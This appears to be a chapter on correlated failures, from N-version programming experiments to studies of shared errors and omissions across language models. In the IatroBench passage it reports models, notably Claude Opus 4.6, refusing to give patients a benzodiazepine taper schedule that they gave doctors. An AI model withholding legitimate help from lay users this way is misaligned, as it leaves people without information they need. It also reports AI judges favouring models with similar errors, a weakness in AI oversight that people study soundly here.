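Avizienis and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticized the experiment for several years. They mainly objected that it had not tested N-version programming as UCLA practised it. They argued that the programmers were students on a class assignment with no prescribed method, that 200 acceptance cases were far too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for programs to differ. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. They also cited their own study, in which six teams wrote a flight-control program, each in a different language. Of the 82 faults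 the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

Knight and Leveson's reply is convincing on most of these points. Their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs, against 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they concede that the UCLA inputs may have been unusually difficult. They argue that a short specification leaves more room for variety. UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, whereas their six-page one stated only what the program had to do. Experience did not prevent correlated failures either, since the faults of a California participant with more than ten years of professional programming caused failures that correlated with those of a Virginia student who had none.

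The critics' low count of identical faults also measured the wrong thing, because different faults can cause coincident failures. Many of the faults in the 1986 programs looked unrelated and were in quite different parts of the code. This puzzled Knight and Leveson until they saw that the connection lay in what each program computed for a particular input.

Joseph's objection to the definition of failure deserves more sympathy. He argued that a system produces a wrong result only if its versions make similar errors, so versions that fail in different ways shouldn't count. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no result has also failed, and that voting on each of the 241 results separately gave the same figures. They are surely right about missile defence, but someone who compares outputs to find where to look would learn something from two different wrong answers.

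Neither side had tested whether better methods would remove the correlation. The reply cites a study of eight programs by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. This makes sense if test designers overlook the same cases as programmers. The UCLA figures are consistent with this, though the numbers are tiny. After the programs had passed acceptance, testing found five more faults, two of which were identical.

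### Later experiments with human programmers

The largest follow-up of the period was a NASA project that included researchers from both camps, among them Knight and Kelly. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) describes how programmers from four universities wrote twenty versions of a program that estimates an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which may be faulty. According to Knight and Leveson, the project reached the same conclusion they had. The average program failed on about 0.6% of inputs, and the average trio, using majority vote, failed on about 0.02%.

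Cai, Lyu and Vouk report in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005) that seven of the twenty programs never failed in 920,746 tests, but as many as eight failed together on some inputs. They compare this with a repeat they ran in Hong Kong in 2002, in which 34 teams of undergraduates wrote the same program in C instead of Pascal. Thirty of those programs passed all 100,000 final tests, and the other four produced only 57 coincident failures.

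Cai and colleagues credit the result to a stable specification, better training and a more orderly process, and treat it as support for N-version programming. Their total is close to the 63 or so coincident failures that independence predicts, but it includes two large departures that offset each other. One pair of programs failed together 25 times, when independence predicts about 8, and another pair never failed together, when it predicts about 17. The experiment had only four failing programs, so it can't settle much, but it shows that a strong correlation isn't inevitable.

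Some teams in both projects also left out the same required step, which was to reduce every sensor reading to its last 12 binary digits before using it. Tests before the final round found this omission in the programs of eleven American teams and four Hong Kong teams, although the Hong Kong teams worked 17 years later and in another programming language.

The most widespread errors in both projects were in the part that displays results, which was the easiest and had clear instructions. Cai and colleagues suggest that programmers overlooked it because it seemed simple and less critical. A point may therefore have a high value of the difficulty function because many authors consider it minor and leave it out, even if it is easy to understand. An AI teacher explaining disinfectants could easily consider the age of a city's pipes minor.

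A few common faults can affect many programs. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes system tests of twenty equivalent programs that revealed 61 distinct faults. Fewer than 12% of these were correlated, but the common ones appeared in as many as 14 programs. Most were trivial, and proper testing would have found them easily.

Experiments with a few dozen programs can't show how the value of a second version changes as programs improve. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) examines 36,123 programs written for a single specification. They came from the Online Judge, a website run from the University of Valladolid where anyone can submit solutions to programming puzzles. The specification was a puzzle about sequences in which an even number is halved and an odd number n becomes 3n + 1.

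In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, a doctoral thesis covering this and many other puzzles, Van der Meulen (2008) discarded the least reliable programs step by step and calculated how pairs from the remaining pool would perform. Pairs of unreliable programs failed almost independently. As the pool became more reliable, the remaining faults became more correlated. For reliable programs, a second version cut the probability of an undetected failure about a hundredfold on average. If each program failed once in 100,000 inputs and the failures were independent, the reduction would be 100,000-fold.

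A likely explanation is that first attempts contain many different faults, few of which survive correction. The 8,069 incorrect first attempts at the 3n + 1 puzzle failed in 1,012 different patterns, only a few of them common. Correction removed the easy faults and left the difficult ones. This fits Knight and Leveson's suspicion about testing, although van der Meulen had no control over how the programmers worked and the programs were very small. If explanations behave similarly, AI teachers will omit fewer risks as they improve, but a growing share of the risks they still omit will be ones that other teachers omit too.

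Such experiments can refute independence, but they can't confirm it for the most reliable systems. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If two of them failed independently, they would fail together once in 10 billion hours. Even if they actually failed together a thousand times as often, once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no coincident failure.

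### AI agents repeat the experiment

In June 2026 Javier Ron, Benoit Baudry and Martin Monperrus published *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, a replication with AI coding agents, which use a language model to write, run and correct code. They gave the original missile defence specification to five agent systems running 23 models between them, and asked each combination of system and model for three programs, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-case acceptance test like the one used in 1986. Most of the rest produced no usable program.

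Of the 48 admitted programs, 27 made no mistakes on a million inputs. The programs still had 429 coincident failures, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently (z = 29.2). Using different languages didn't prevent coincident failures. The Pascal, Python and Rust programs, taken separately, each produced 419.

Nearly all of these came from one geometric shortcut. Two of the fifteen conditions require the program to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which means finding the smallest circle that encloses them. Many agents instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. The two circles are the same unless the triangle has an angle of more than 90 degrees. Then the circumcircle is larger than necessary, because a circle with the longest side as its diameter already encloses all three points. The agents missed this case, as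 the students had missed the angle of 180 degrees.

Changing the agent helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same agent system and 55% of pairs from different systems. But the programs from one system, OpenAI's Codex, never failed, so adding any of them to a group would have exposed the shortcut.

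Ron and colleagues then formed every possible trio from the 48 programs and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, but almost no trio had a failure count near that average. The published counts imply that 18 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, while the other 30 handled them correctly. Assuming that the same shortcut gives the same wrong output, a trio fails on all 419 inputs if it includes at least two of the 18 programs, and on none of them otherwise.

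| Programs with the shortcut | Number of trios | Majority vote | Outputs differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,060 | Right | No |
| One | 7,830 | Right | Yes |
| Two | 4,590 | Wrong | Yes |
| Three | 816 | Wrong | No |

Two programs with the shortcut outvote the one without it on all 419 inputs, so 5,406 trios (31%) still have 419 failures, while almost all the others have none. An engineer who looked for differences instead of counting votes would miss the shortcut only in the 816 trios (5%) where all three programs share it. In the 4,590 trios with only one correct program, that program is like a teacher who warns about lead when the two others leave it out.

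The experiment shares its predecessor's weakness of testing only one task, and each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* presents the result as strong evidence that the method is useful in practice. That seems fair for voting on average, but an engineer who happened to choose one of the 5,406 bad trios would have gained nothing on the inputs that mattered. The engineer also could not have recognised a bad trio by how varied its code looked. Most research on AI-written code measures correctness or variety, and neither shows whether programs fail independently, as *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) argues.

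### From programs to explanations

The forgotten angle, the missing 12-bit step and the circle shortcut all came from programmers who were supposed to be working separately. Each programmer treated a familiar part of the problem as the whole problem, a mistake that isn't specific to software. An AI teacher makes much the same mistake when it explains a change of disinfectant only in terms of water treatment.

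The size of the effect is harder to apply to AI teachers. The programmers had a document that stated exactly what to compute, so a missing case was always an error. Teachers who write for a layperson have to leave things out and judge for themselves what to omit. They will probably omit decisive factors far more often than the 1986 programs failed, and these experiments give no reason to expect the teachers' r to be anywhere near 0.02.

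Programs are also much easier to compare than explanations. A computer can check 241 true-or-false results instantly, and any difference is real. Even so, harmless rounding differences made correct programs appear to fail in an earlier experiment, so Knight and Leveson had to give all their programmers a common routine for comparing numbers. Two explanations of the same plan will differ in nearly every sentence, so someone has to decide which differences concern the plan and which only the wording.

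The researchers could count shared failures only because they had a reference program. Without one, the 816 trios in which every program took the shortcut would have looked sound. The director has no complete list of decisive factors to check the teachers against, and an expert who wrote one might forget the same things they did. Knight and Leveson acknowledged a small version of this problem, in that a fault common to all 27 programs and the reference program would have gone unnoticed.

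Finally, the experiment ran each program on a million inputs, but a teacher usually gives only one explanation. The two programs that lacked the 180-degree case still disagreed on 194 inputs, because their methods differed elsewhere. The director could give the teachers more chances to disagree by asking each one what the plan would mean for particular places, such as a house built in 1920, a new school and a hospital. The director wouldn't need to suspect a problem with lead to ask these questions, and a teacher that left lead out of a general explanation might well mention it when describing what would happen in the old house.

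## Do language models from different makers make the same errors?

Language models from different companies get the same questions wrong more often than they would if their errors were independent, and they often choose the same wrong answer. Estimates of the size of this effect vary, partly because studies measure different things. Most studies use multiple-choice tests, which let researchers mark thousands of answers automatically.

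### How to measure shared errors

Counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because accurate models agree mostly by being right. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right on about 81% if their errors are independent. Some researchers therefore look only at the questions that both models got wrong. On a four-option question, two models picking at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time.

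In practice, some wrong options are more tempting than others. Many people who don't know the capital of Australia say Sydney, so two strangers can easily give the same wrong answer. A match rate above a third therefore doesn't show that two models have a common origin.

The water director needs to know how often both teachers fail, which depends on the correlation r. A study that reports only how often wrong answers match doesn't give r, because two models could seldom be wrong together but nearly always give the same wrong answer when they are.

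### Hundreds of models on two leaderboards

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards. The leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm, compared with 12.7% and 33% expected from random choice. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

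They then ran a regression to estimate the separate effect of each of several factors on how often two models matched. On Hugging Face, pairs from the same company matched 6.6 percentage points more often, and pairs with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy had a much larger effect. The fitted equation gives a match rate of 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. The director would naturally choose the most accurate teachers available, but by this estimate they are also more likely to match.

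Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which is closer to the director's problem than a multiple-choice test. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When language models did the ranking, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not every rejection was a mistake. But a good applicant whom all the models ranked low would get no interview, much as the director would not hear about a risk that every teacher left out.

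Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models err more alike. Their measure, CAPA, uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. It works out how often two models would agree if each picked options according to those probabilities, and compares this with the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

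CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If their answers were unrelated, both would be right 64% of the time and they would choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3), so they would be expected to agree about 65% of the time. If they actually agree 75% of the time, CAPA is 0.28. A CAPA of 0 means the models are no more alike than unrelated models, and 1 means they always agree.

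Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group that came from other developers. Average CAPA rose with accuracy on both tests they used.

They also found that shared errors distort how one model marks another. Nine models judged free-text answers without seeing the correct ones, and all nine gave higher scores to models that made similar errors to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For instance, a Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model 41%. If a director asks a second AI teacher to check the first one's explanation, the second may overlook an omission that it would have made itself.

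### Are some questions just hard?

Both studies compared models with a baseline that ignores how hard each question is. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the leaderboard data with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Once they accounted for difficulty, the excess correlation mostly shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

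This result is less reassuring for the director than it sounds. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, separate authors fail together because they find the same problems hard, so adjusting the statistics for difficulty removes the correlation that leaves the director uninformed. Shared difficulty does affect the remedy, because if almost every language model finds a factor hard, buying the second teacher from another company won't help much.

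Jo and colleagues also point out that their method is circular, because it infers difficulty from the models' own answers. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the method classed any question those models all got wrong as hard, so the errors looked almost unrelated. The correlation appeared when they added models from other companies. They also prove that a flexible enough set of assumptions can explain away any pattern of agreement. On Hugging Face, however, they found clusters of models that matched developer and model family better than they matched subject or overall accuracy, and they conclude that some real similarity remains there.

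Kohli (2026) used another measure of difficulty and got a very different answer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli treated their majority label as correct. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas independent errors would have given about 94%. Difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed on an item, explained only 6.8% of that gap, or 13.5% with a finer scale. The models shared a tendency to label pairs as contradictions when people did not.

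The two results are compatible because Jo and colleagues measured difficulty for models, while Kohli measured it for people. Risks that any water engineer would consider obvious could still be hard for AI teachers, and the engineer would have no way to guess which ones.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for tempting wrong options. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question drew models to the same wrong answer. Across ten tests, the pairs' agreement on wrong answers still averaged roughly 0.09 to 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Pairs whose writing differed more in structure had the lower values. The correction uses each model's overall error rate, so hard questions may account for part of the remaining agreement.

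### How strong is the correlation in recent models?

Three studies from 2026 report the correlation r itself. The last column of the table applies each figure to two teachers who each omit the lead 20% of the time, assuming that omissions are as strongly correlated as these errors.

| Models compared | r | Both omit the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 4.0% |
| Leading models with open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 5.1% |
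| Seven models (*Wavering Oracles*) | 0.285 | 8.6% |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 10.3% |
| Leading models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.42 | 10.7% |

Hossain and colleagues report the most encouraging result: almost no correlation between the errors of leading commercial models and those of open-weight models, which anyone can download. They did not identify the cause. If the open-weight models just made more random mistakes, the low correlation would be of little help, because a second teacher's lower reliability can cancel the benefit of making different errors. The same study found that the errors of Gemini models correlated with one another at 0.40, slightly less than those of leading models from different companies.

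Models from different companies can still make similar errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the larger of two Qwen models made errors more like those of a Gemma model than those of the smaller Qwen model. The gain from replacing one model's verdicts with those of a two-stage check was largest, at 10 percentage points, when their errors were least alike, and was only 3 points when their errors were most alike. The comparison covered six set-ups, so this pattern is only suggestive.

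*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a much higher correlation, averaging 0.77, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Spiro asked each model for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Spiro concludes that the three models work like a single oracle with some noise.

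That conclusion is too strong, because both errors in each pair are calculated from the same outcome. If two people ignored the questions and wrote down random numbers between 0 and 1, and half the events happened, their errors would be strongly correlated even though their forecasts were unrelated. The variance of the outcome would be 1/4 and the variance of each person's numbers would be 1/12, so the correlation would be (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75. A better sign of shared error is that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

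*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports on fifteen small models that made rough estimates of quantities, with no options to choose from. The average errors of two models had a correlation of 0.83, which fell to between 0.60 and 0.69 after corrections for extreme questions and for a general tendency to err more on very large or small quantities. Repeated answers from one model varied independently around that model's average error. Asking the same model repeatedly would therefore cancel the random variation but leave the error it shares with the others.

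Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how often models make errors that repeated questions won't reveal. They gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions, then changed each question in up to ten ways, such as by reordering the options or translating it. In 60% of the cases where a model was wrong, its answers hardly varied between versions. They calculated that independent models would share about 45 errors on the 4,264 items the two had in common. The two models shared 282, and on 159 of these both were consistently wrong. The calculation ignores differences in difficulty, and the items are variations on at most 800 questions, so one hard question could count several times. Even so, a reader who tested either model's wrong answer by rephrasing the question would usually have seen the same answer again, and the other model would sometimes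 have given the same answer.

### Right answers that a vote misses

On the Colombian law questions, the majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. The models' average accuracy was about 75%, so a majority would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent. Instead, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

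Part of that 98.4% is luck, because at least one of fifteen people guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time. The best single model, which scored 90.5%, gives firmer evidence because it was right and the vote was wrong on at least 19 of the 305 questions.

The right answer is therefore often among the models' answers, but counting votes can't identify it. There were only five questions that every model got wrong. One asked which authority is responsible for consumer protection, and the correct answer was "both". The models tended to choose a specific option over one like this. A model that names only one of two responsible authorities has left out the other, so this shared error looks much like a shared omission.

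In Kohli's data, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right on 290 and wrong on 29. A reader comparing the answers could not have spotted those 29 errors. On the other 22 items, the models split between two wrong answers, so a reader would have seen that something was in doubt. If the errors had been omissions, the reader would have seen no disagreement on any of the 51.

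Software can recover some correct answers that a vote misses. In *Wavering Oracles* (2026), the best of seven models scored 95.3% and the most common answer scored 88.6%, while at least one of the seven was right 97.3% of the time. For a separate group of three models, a program trained to choose between their answers closed 36% of the gap between the vote and the best possible choice. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable one model's answer is according to a second model. On one large test, this measure predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty for 12 of 15 pairs. Both methods assess answers that a model has given, so neither can assess a risk that the model left out.

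### Why might models share errors?

The most obvious explanation for shared errors is that companies train their models on much the same text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four companies' models on 3,000 yes-or-no facts about the world's writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of them, which the paper attributes to texts the models have in common. Spiro found that the models' forecasting errors varied by topic much as human forecasters' errors did before ChatGPT existed. This would fit a bias inherited from human writing, but the comparison covers only five topics. Neither study trained models on different texts to see whether the shared errors would disappear.

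Companies can also train a model on another model's answers, which could pass on mistakes directly. This might explain pairs such as the two near-identical models on Helm, but Kim and colleagues had no evidence of how the makers had trained them. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers to limit this effect, but one developer could still have trained a model on another's output.

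After a model has learned from large amounts of text, its maker usually trains it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Goel and colleagues found that the link between capability and similar errors was stronger among models with this further training. They also studied models built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer design, and found that a different architecture may not be enough to make errors more diverse. They describe both analyses as preliminary. In Kim and colleagues' regression, models with the same architecture agreed more, but such models often have other things in common.

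Some of the similarity may arise because language models have improved. Like the more reliable programs in van der Meulen's study, they may have lost the errors unique to each and kept those that are hard to remove. Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains their trend, since they found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. To test any of these causes properly, researchers would need to change one factor and keep the rest fixed. Goel and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to others without also making it less capable.

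### What multiple-choice tests can miss

Some shared errors are mistakes in the answer key. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions has 30 wrong entries in its key, and two models answer all 30 correctly. Both models are then marked wrong on the same 30 questions. These are a tenth of the recorded errors for a model with 300, but half for a model with 60. Faulty keys can make better models seem more alike in their mistakes even if they aren't. The size of the problem varies. The study of rough estimates flagged 5.5% of its key as doubtful, but removing those questions changed the average error very little. The Colombian researchers found one faulty item among their hardest questions, and several that no model could have answered without a missing document.

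Some patterns in models' errors also come from a question's format rather than its subject. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that the same models got right or wrong together. Across 24 models, the strongest pattern beyond general skill was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter instead of the question. The pattern came largely from one small model, and little of it remained without that model.

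Models' preferences for certain answer letters don't fully explain their shared errors. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, compared with the 27% to 38% expected from the letters each model tends to choose when wrong. Each comparison rests on only 12 to 15 questions, and Ding warns that some answers in the key may be wrong.

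The largest studies are also the oldest. The models on the two leaderboards are far behind today's best, and nobody has repeated a study that large with current models. Newer studies had similar results but tested fewer models. In the Colombian study, the strongest models gave the most similar answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A more basic difficulty is that test questions direct models to the fact being tested. The Colombian models did much worse when they had to write an answer. The best scored 90.5% on multiple choice, but none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for the correctness of its free text. A model explaining something to a layperson has even less direction, because nobody has asked about the decisive factor. Two teachers could both answer correctly that chloramine can release lead from old pipes, and so have no errors to correlate,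 yet both leave it out when the director asks them to explain the plan.

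## Do different models leave out the same things when they simplify?

A teacher may fail to tell the director about a decisive factor because it doesn't know the factor, knows it but doesn't connect it with this plan, or thinks of it but decides the director can do without it. Multiple-choice tests measure only whether the teacher knows the factor.

Suppose 95% of AI teachers know that chloramine can release lead from old pipes. Of those, 90% think of it when they read the plan, and 70% of those include it in a short explanation. Then about 60% of teachers mention the lead (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7) and 40% omit it, but ignorance accounts for only 5 of those 40 percentage points. Omissions could therefore be more or less correlated than wrong answers. Two teachers with different gaps in their knowledge could both omit the lead because they consider pipes too technical for a director, while two that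 get the same test questions wrong might differ in what they choose to mention.

### How often do models leave out something important?

Most of the direct evidence comes from medicine, where doctors can list what a good answer should contain. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test from 100 cases in which a physician had asked a specialist for advice. Doctors rated the benefit and harm of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular test. Twenty language models and four clinical AI tools wrote recommendations for the cases. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions.

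The automatic grader often counted an action as omitted if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model might reasonably leave to the doctor. The test could also have missed some omissions, especially those that models share, because eight language models proposed the possible actions before physicians checked them. An action that none of the eight proposed would probably not be on the list, so leaving it out would not count as an error.

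Wu and colleagues also had models review one another's recommendations. Teams of models from different companies did better than single-company teams that reviewed their own work, which suggests that models from different companies made some different errors. But the gain depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer, and the comparison doesn't show which omissions the models shared.

*Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (Ni, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) also found more omissions than false statements, in a test of mental-health advice. Annotators read Llama 3.3's answers to 2,075 artificial questions and found that 13.2% of the answers left out necessary content and 6.5% contained false or fabricated content. On questions about crisis and suicide, the figures were 36.2% and 4.3%, so omissions were most common where they could do the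 most harm. Because the study tested only one model, it can't show whether another would have supplied the missing advice.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models stated conclusions more broadly than the research supported, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Similarly, a summary of research on disinfectants might keep the finding that chloramine reduces by-products but drop the condition that the utility must control corrosion. Many models share this tendency, but they don't necessarily drop the same qualifications, since two models could each leave out half of them without any overlap.

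Models rarely omit critical points when the request makes clear what the user needs. Roy (2026), in *Beyond Omission*, gave three models 157 tasks in English, Bengali and a mixture of the two. One task asked for the safest immediate response when a computer's files suddenly have unfamiliar extensions and won't open. Before running the models, Roy listed the points each answer needed and marked a point as critical if leaving it out could by itself defeat the task or create a serious risk. No model left out more than 3% of the critical points in any language. GPT-6.1 Sol omitted none in English, so the three models shared no critical omission in English.

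A request to explain a water plan gives much less guidance than Roy's tasks. The models could also answer at length, with median English answers of 255 to 598 words. Their most common fault was covering a critical point inadequately, such as by giving a safeguard without its condition. An AI teacher that advised the director to "monitor water quality" after the change would have touched on the danger without telling the director about the lead.

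### The same question from a patient and a doctor

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether models tell patients less than they tell doctors. Gringras, a physician, wrote 60 clinical scenarios and listed six to eight critical actions that a good answer to each should cover. Six models answered every scenario ten times. Each graded answer received one score from 0 to 3 for harmful statements and another from 0 to 4 for harmful omissions. GPT-5.2 had the lowest average for harmful statements, 0.09, but its average for omissions was 1.13, partly because some of its answers were blank.

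Forty-four of the scenarios form 22 pairs, in which a patient asks in one version and a doctor in the other. In one pair, a patient who has taken the sedative alprazolam for three years has ten days of pills left, can't see a new psychiatrist for six weeks, and asks for a schedule for reducing the dose safely. In the other version, a psychiatrist asks how to manage a patient in the same situation. Gringras examined five answers to each version, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the psychiatrist a schedule every time and refused to give the patient one every time. It did warn the patient that stopping suddenly is dangerous, and it suggested ways to get a prescription.

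The other models showed a similar but weaker pattern. Each model answered the patient five times, and of those 30 answers, six fully met the requirement for a schedule and ten partly met it. Of the answers to the psychiatrist, 18 fully met it and eight partly met it.

All five models that Gringras could compare told patients less than doctors on average. Gringras could not compare GPT-5.2 because it returned no text for a third of the doctors' questions, possibly after reaching its output limit. In the table, a positive gap means more harmful omissions for patients. The last two columns cover eight of the pairs and only those critical actions that conflict with a model's safety training, such as giving a layperson a dosing schedule.

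| Model | Gap in omission score | Actions covered for patients | Actions covered for doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.65 | 73.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 35.4% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.37 | 72.4% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.31 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Mistral Large | 0.18 | 79.0% | 87.6% |
| All five | 0.38 | 68.9% | 82.0% |

Patients and doctors heard about nearly the same share of the other critical actions (71.2% and 72.9%). The models therefore seem to have held back particular kinds of advice from patients rather than shortening everything. The evidence is moderate, since this contrast falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07) when each of the eight pairs counts as one observation.

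These results come from what Gringras calls the structured evaluation, in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked all the answers, including its own, against the list of critical actions. In a separate method, Gemini 3 Flash was the primary judge, using a rubric that is lenient towards answers that refuse a request but refer the patient to usable help. Its scores also showed more harmful omissions for patients, with an average gap of 0.22, but most of that came from Llama 4, whose gap was 0.83, while Claude's was 0.06. The two averages come from different sets of answers, so they aren't directly comparable. Both methods support the conclusion that patients were told less on average, but they differ on which models were responsible.

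The paired questions also differ in wording and in at least one clinical detail, so the stated profession may not explain the whole gap.

For AI teachers, the result suggests that a factor's difficulty depends partly on the reader. Every teacher the director consults is writing for someone who isn't a chemist. If this makes each of them more likely to drop the same point, they will tend to omit it together, even if they learned from entirely different texts. The effect on joint omissions can be large. In the table, the average model failed to cover 18% of the sensitive actions for doctors and 31% for patients. If two teachers had these omission rates and their omissions were otherwise independent, both would omit a given action about 3% of the time for a doctor and 10% of the time for a patient. A director might recover some of the lost points by asking as an expert would.

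The water director needs a warning about lead, whereas the models mostly withheld instructions that a patient might misuse. Claude still warned the patient about stopping suddenly. The same caution might make an AI teacher more likely to warn the director. IatroBench shows that writing for a lay reader can be a common cause of omission, but it doesn't show that models leave out warnings.

### Omissions that several models shared

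Gringras's published results allow a small check for shared omissions, although the study was not designed to measure them. Eleven scenarios have exactly one critical action that conflicts with safety training. The structured evaluation graded one answer from each of the six models to each scenario, so the published percentages show how many models missed the action entirely. The table excludes one blank answer from GPT-5.2.

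| Models that missed the action | Number of scenarios |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| One | 1 |
| Three | 1 |
| Four | 1 |
| Five | 1 |
| All six | 1 |

On average, a model missed 29% of these actions. If the misses were independent, two models would both miss an action less than 9% of the time. A randomly chosen pair actually did so 21% of the time, a correlation of about 0.6. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this pattern when most factors are easy and a few are very hard.

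A broader measure gives a lower correlation. On the 42 scenarios with one graded answer per model, DeepSeek, Mistral, Gemini and Claude each received an omission score of 2 or worse between five and ten times. Pairs of these models both scored this badly on the same scenario about three times as often as they would if their scores were independent, with an average r of about 0.4. This measure is less direct, because two models with equally bad scores may have left out different things.

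The action that all six models missed was in a scenario where a doctor asked about telling a panic attack from a heart problem, so writing for a lay reader can't explain the omission. In a scenario about a severe allergic reaction with no epinephrine available, five models missed the sensitive action and the sixth covered it only partly.

Both correlations probably overstate how often models share omissions on ordinary questions. Apart from six controls, Gringras kept only scenarios that triggered caution in at least four models during pilot tests. This excluded scenarios in which only one model held back, the kind of case where a second teacher would help. Claude Opus 4.6 graded every answer, so if it misjudged what counts as covering an action, several models could appear to share an omission.

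*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) gives a clearer example of a shared omission. Five models assessed places where several sensors at once showed readings of 70% to 95% of their individual limits. US workplace standards have an index for combined exposure to chemicals, which adds up each reading as a fraction of its limit. A total above 1 is too much, and two gases at 80% of their limits total 1.6. All five models checked the sensors one by one, found each reading within its safe range and concluded that the place was safe. They rarely or never advised any precaution.

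A reader who compared those five assessments would have found five lists of acceptable readings and little or nothing to question. The omission resembles the one in Washington, where the lead came from a combination of conditions. An AI teacher could correctly describe each feature of a plan separately and still miss a danger that arises only when the features occur together.

Models may also underrate the same risks. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that five models all rated cybersecurity risks lower than human experts did. The study compared only ratings, but if AI teachers leave out the risks that seem least serious, a shared tendency like this could make them leave out the same ones.

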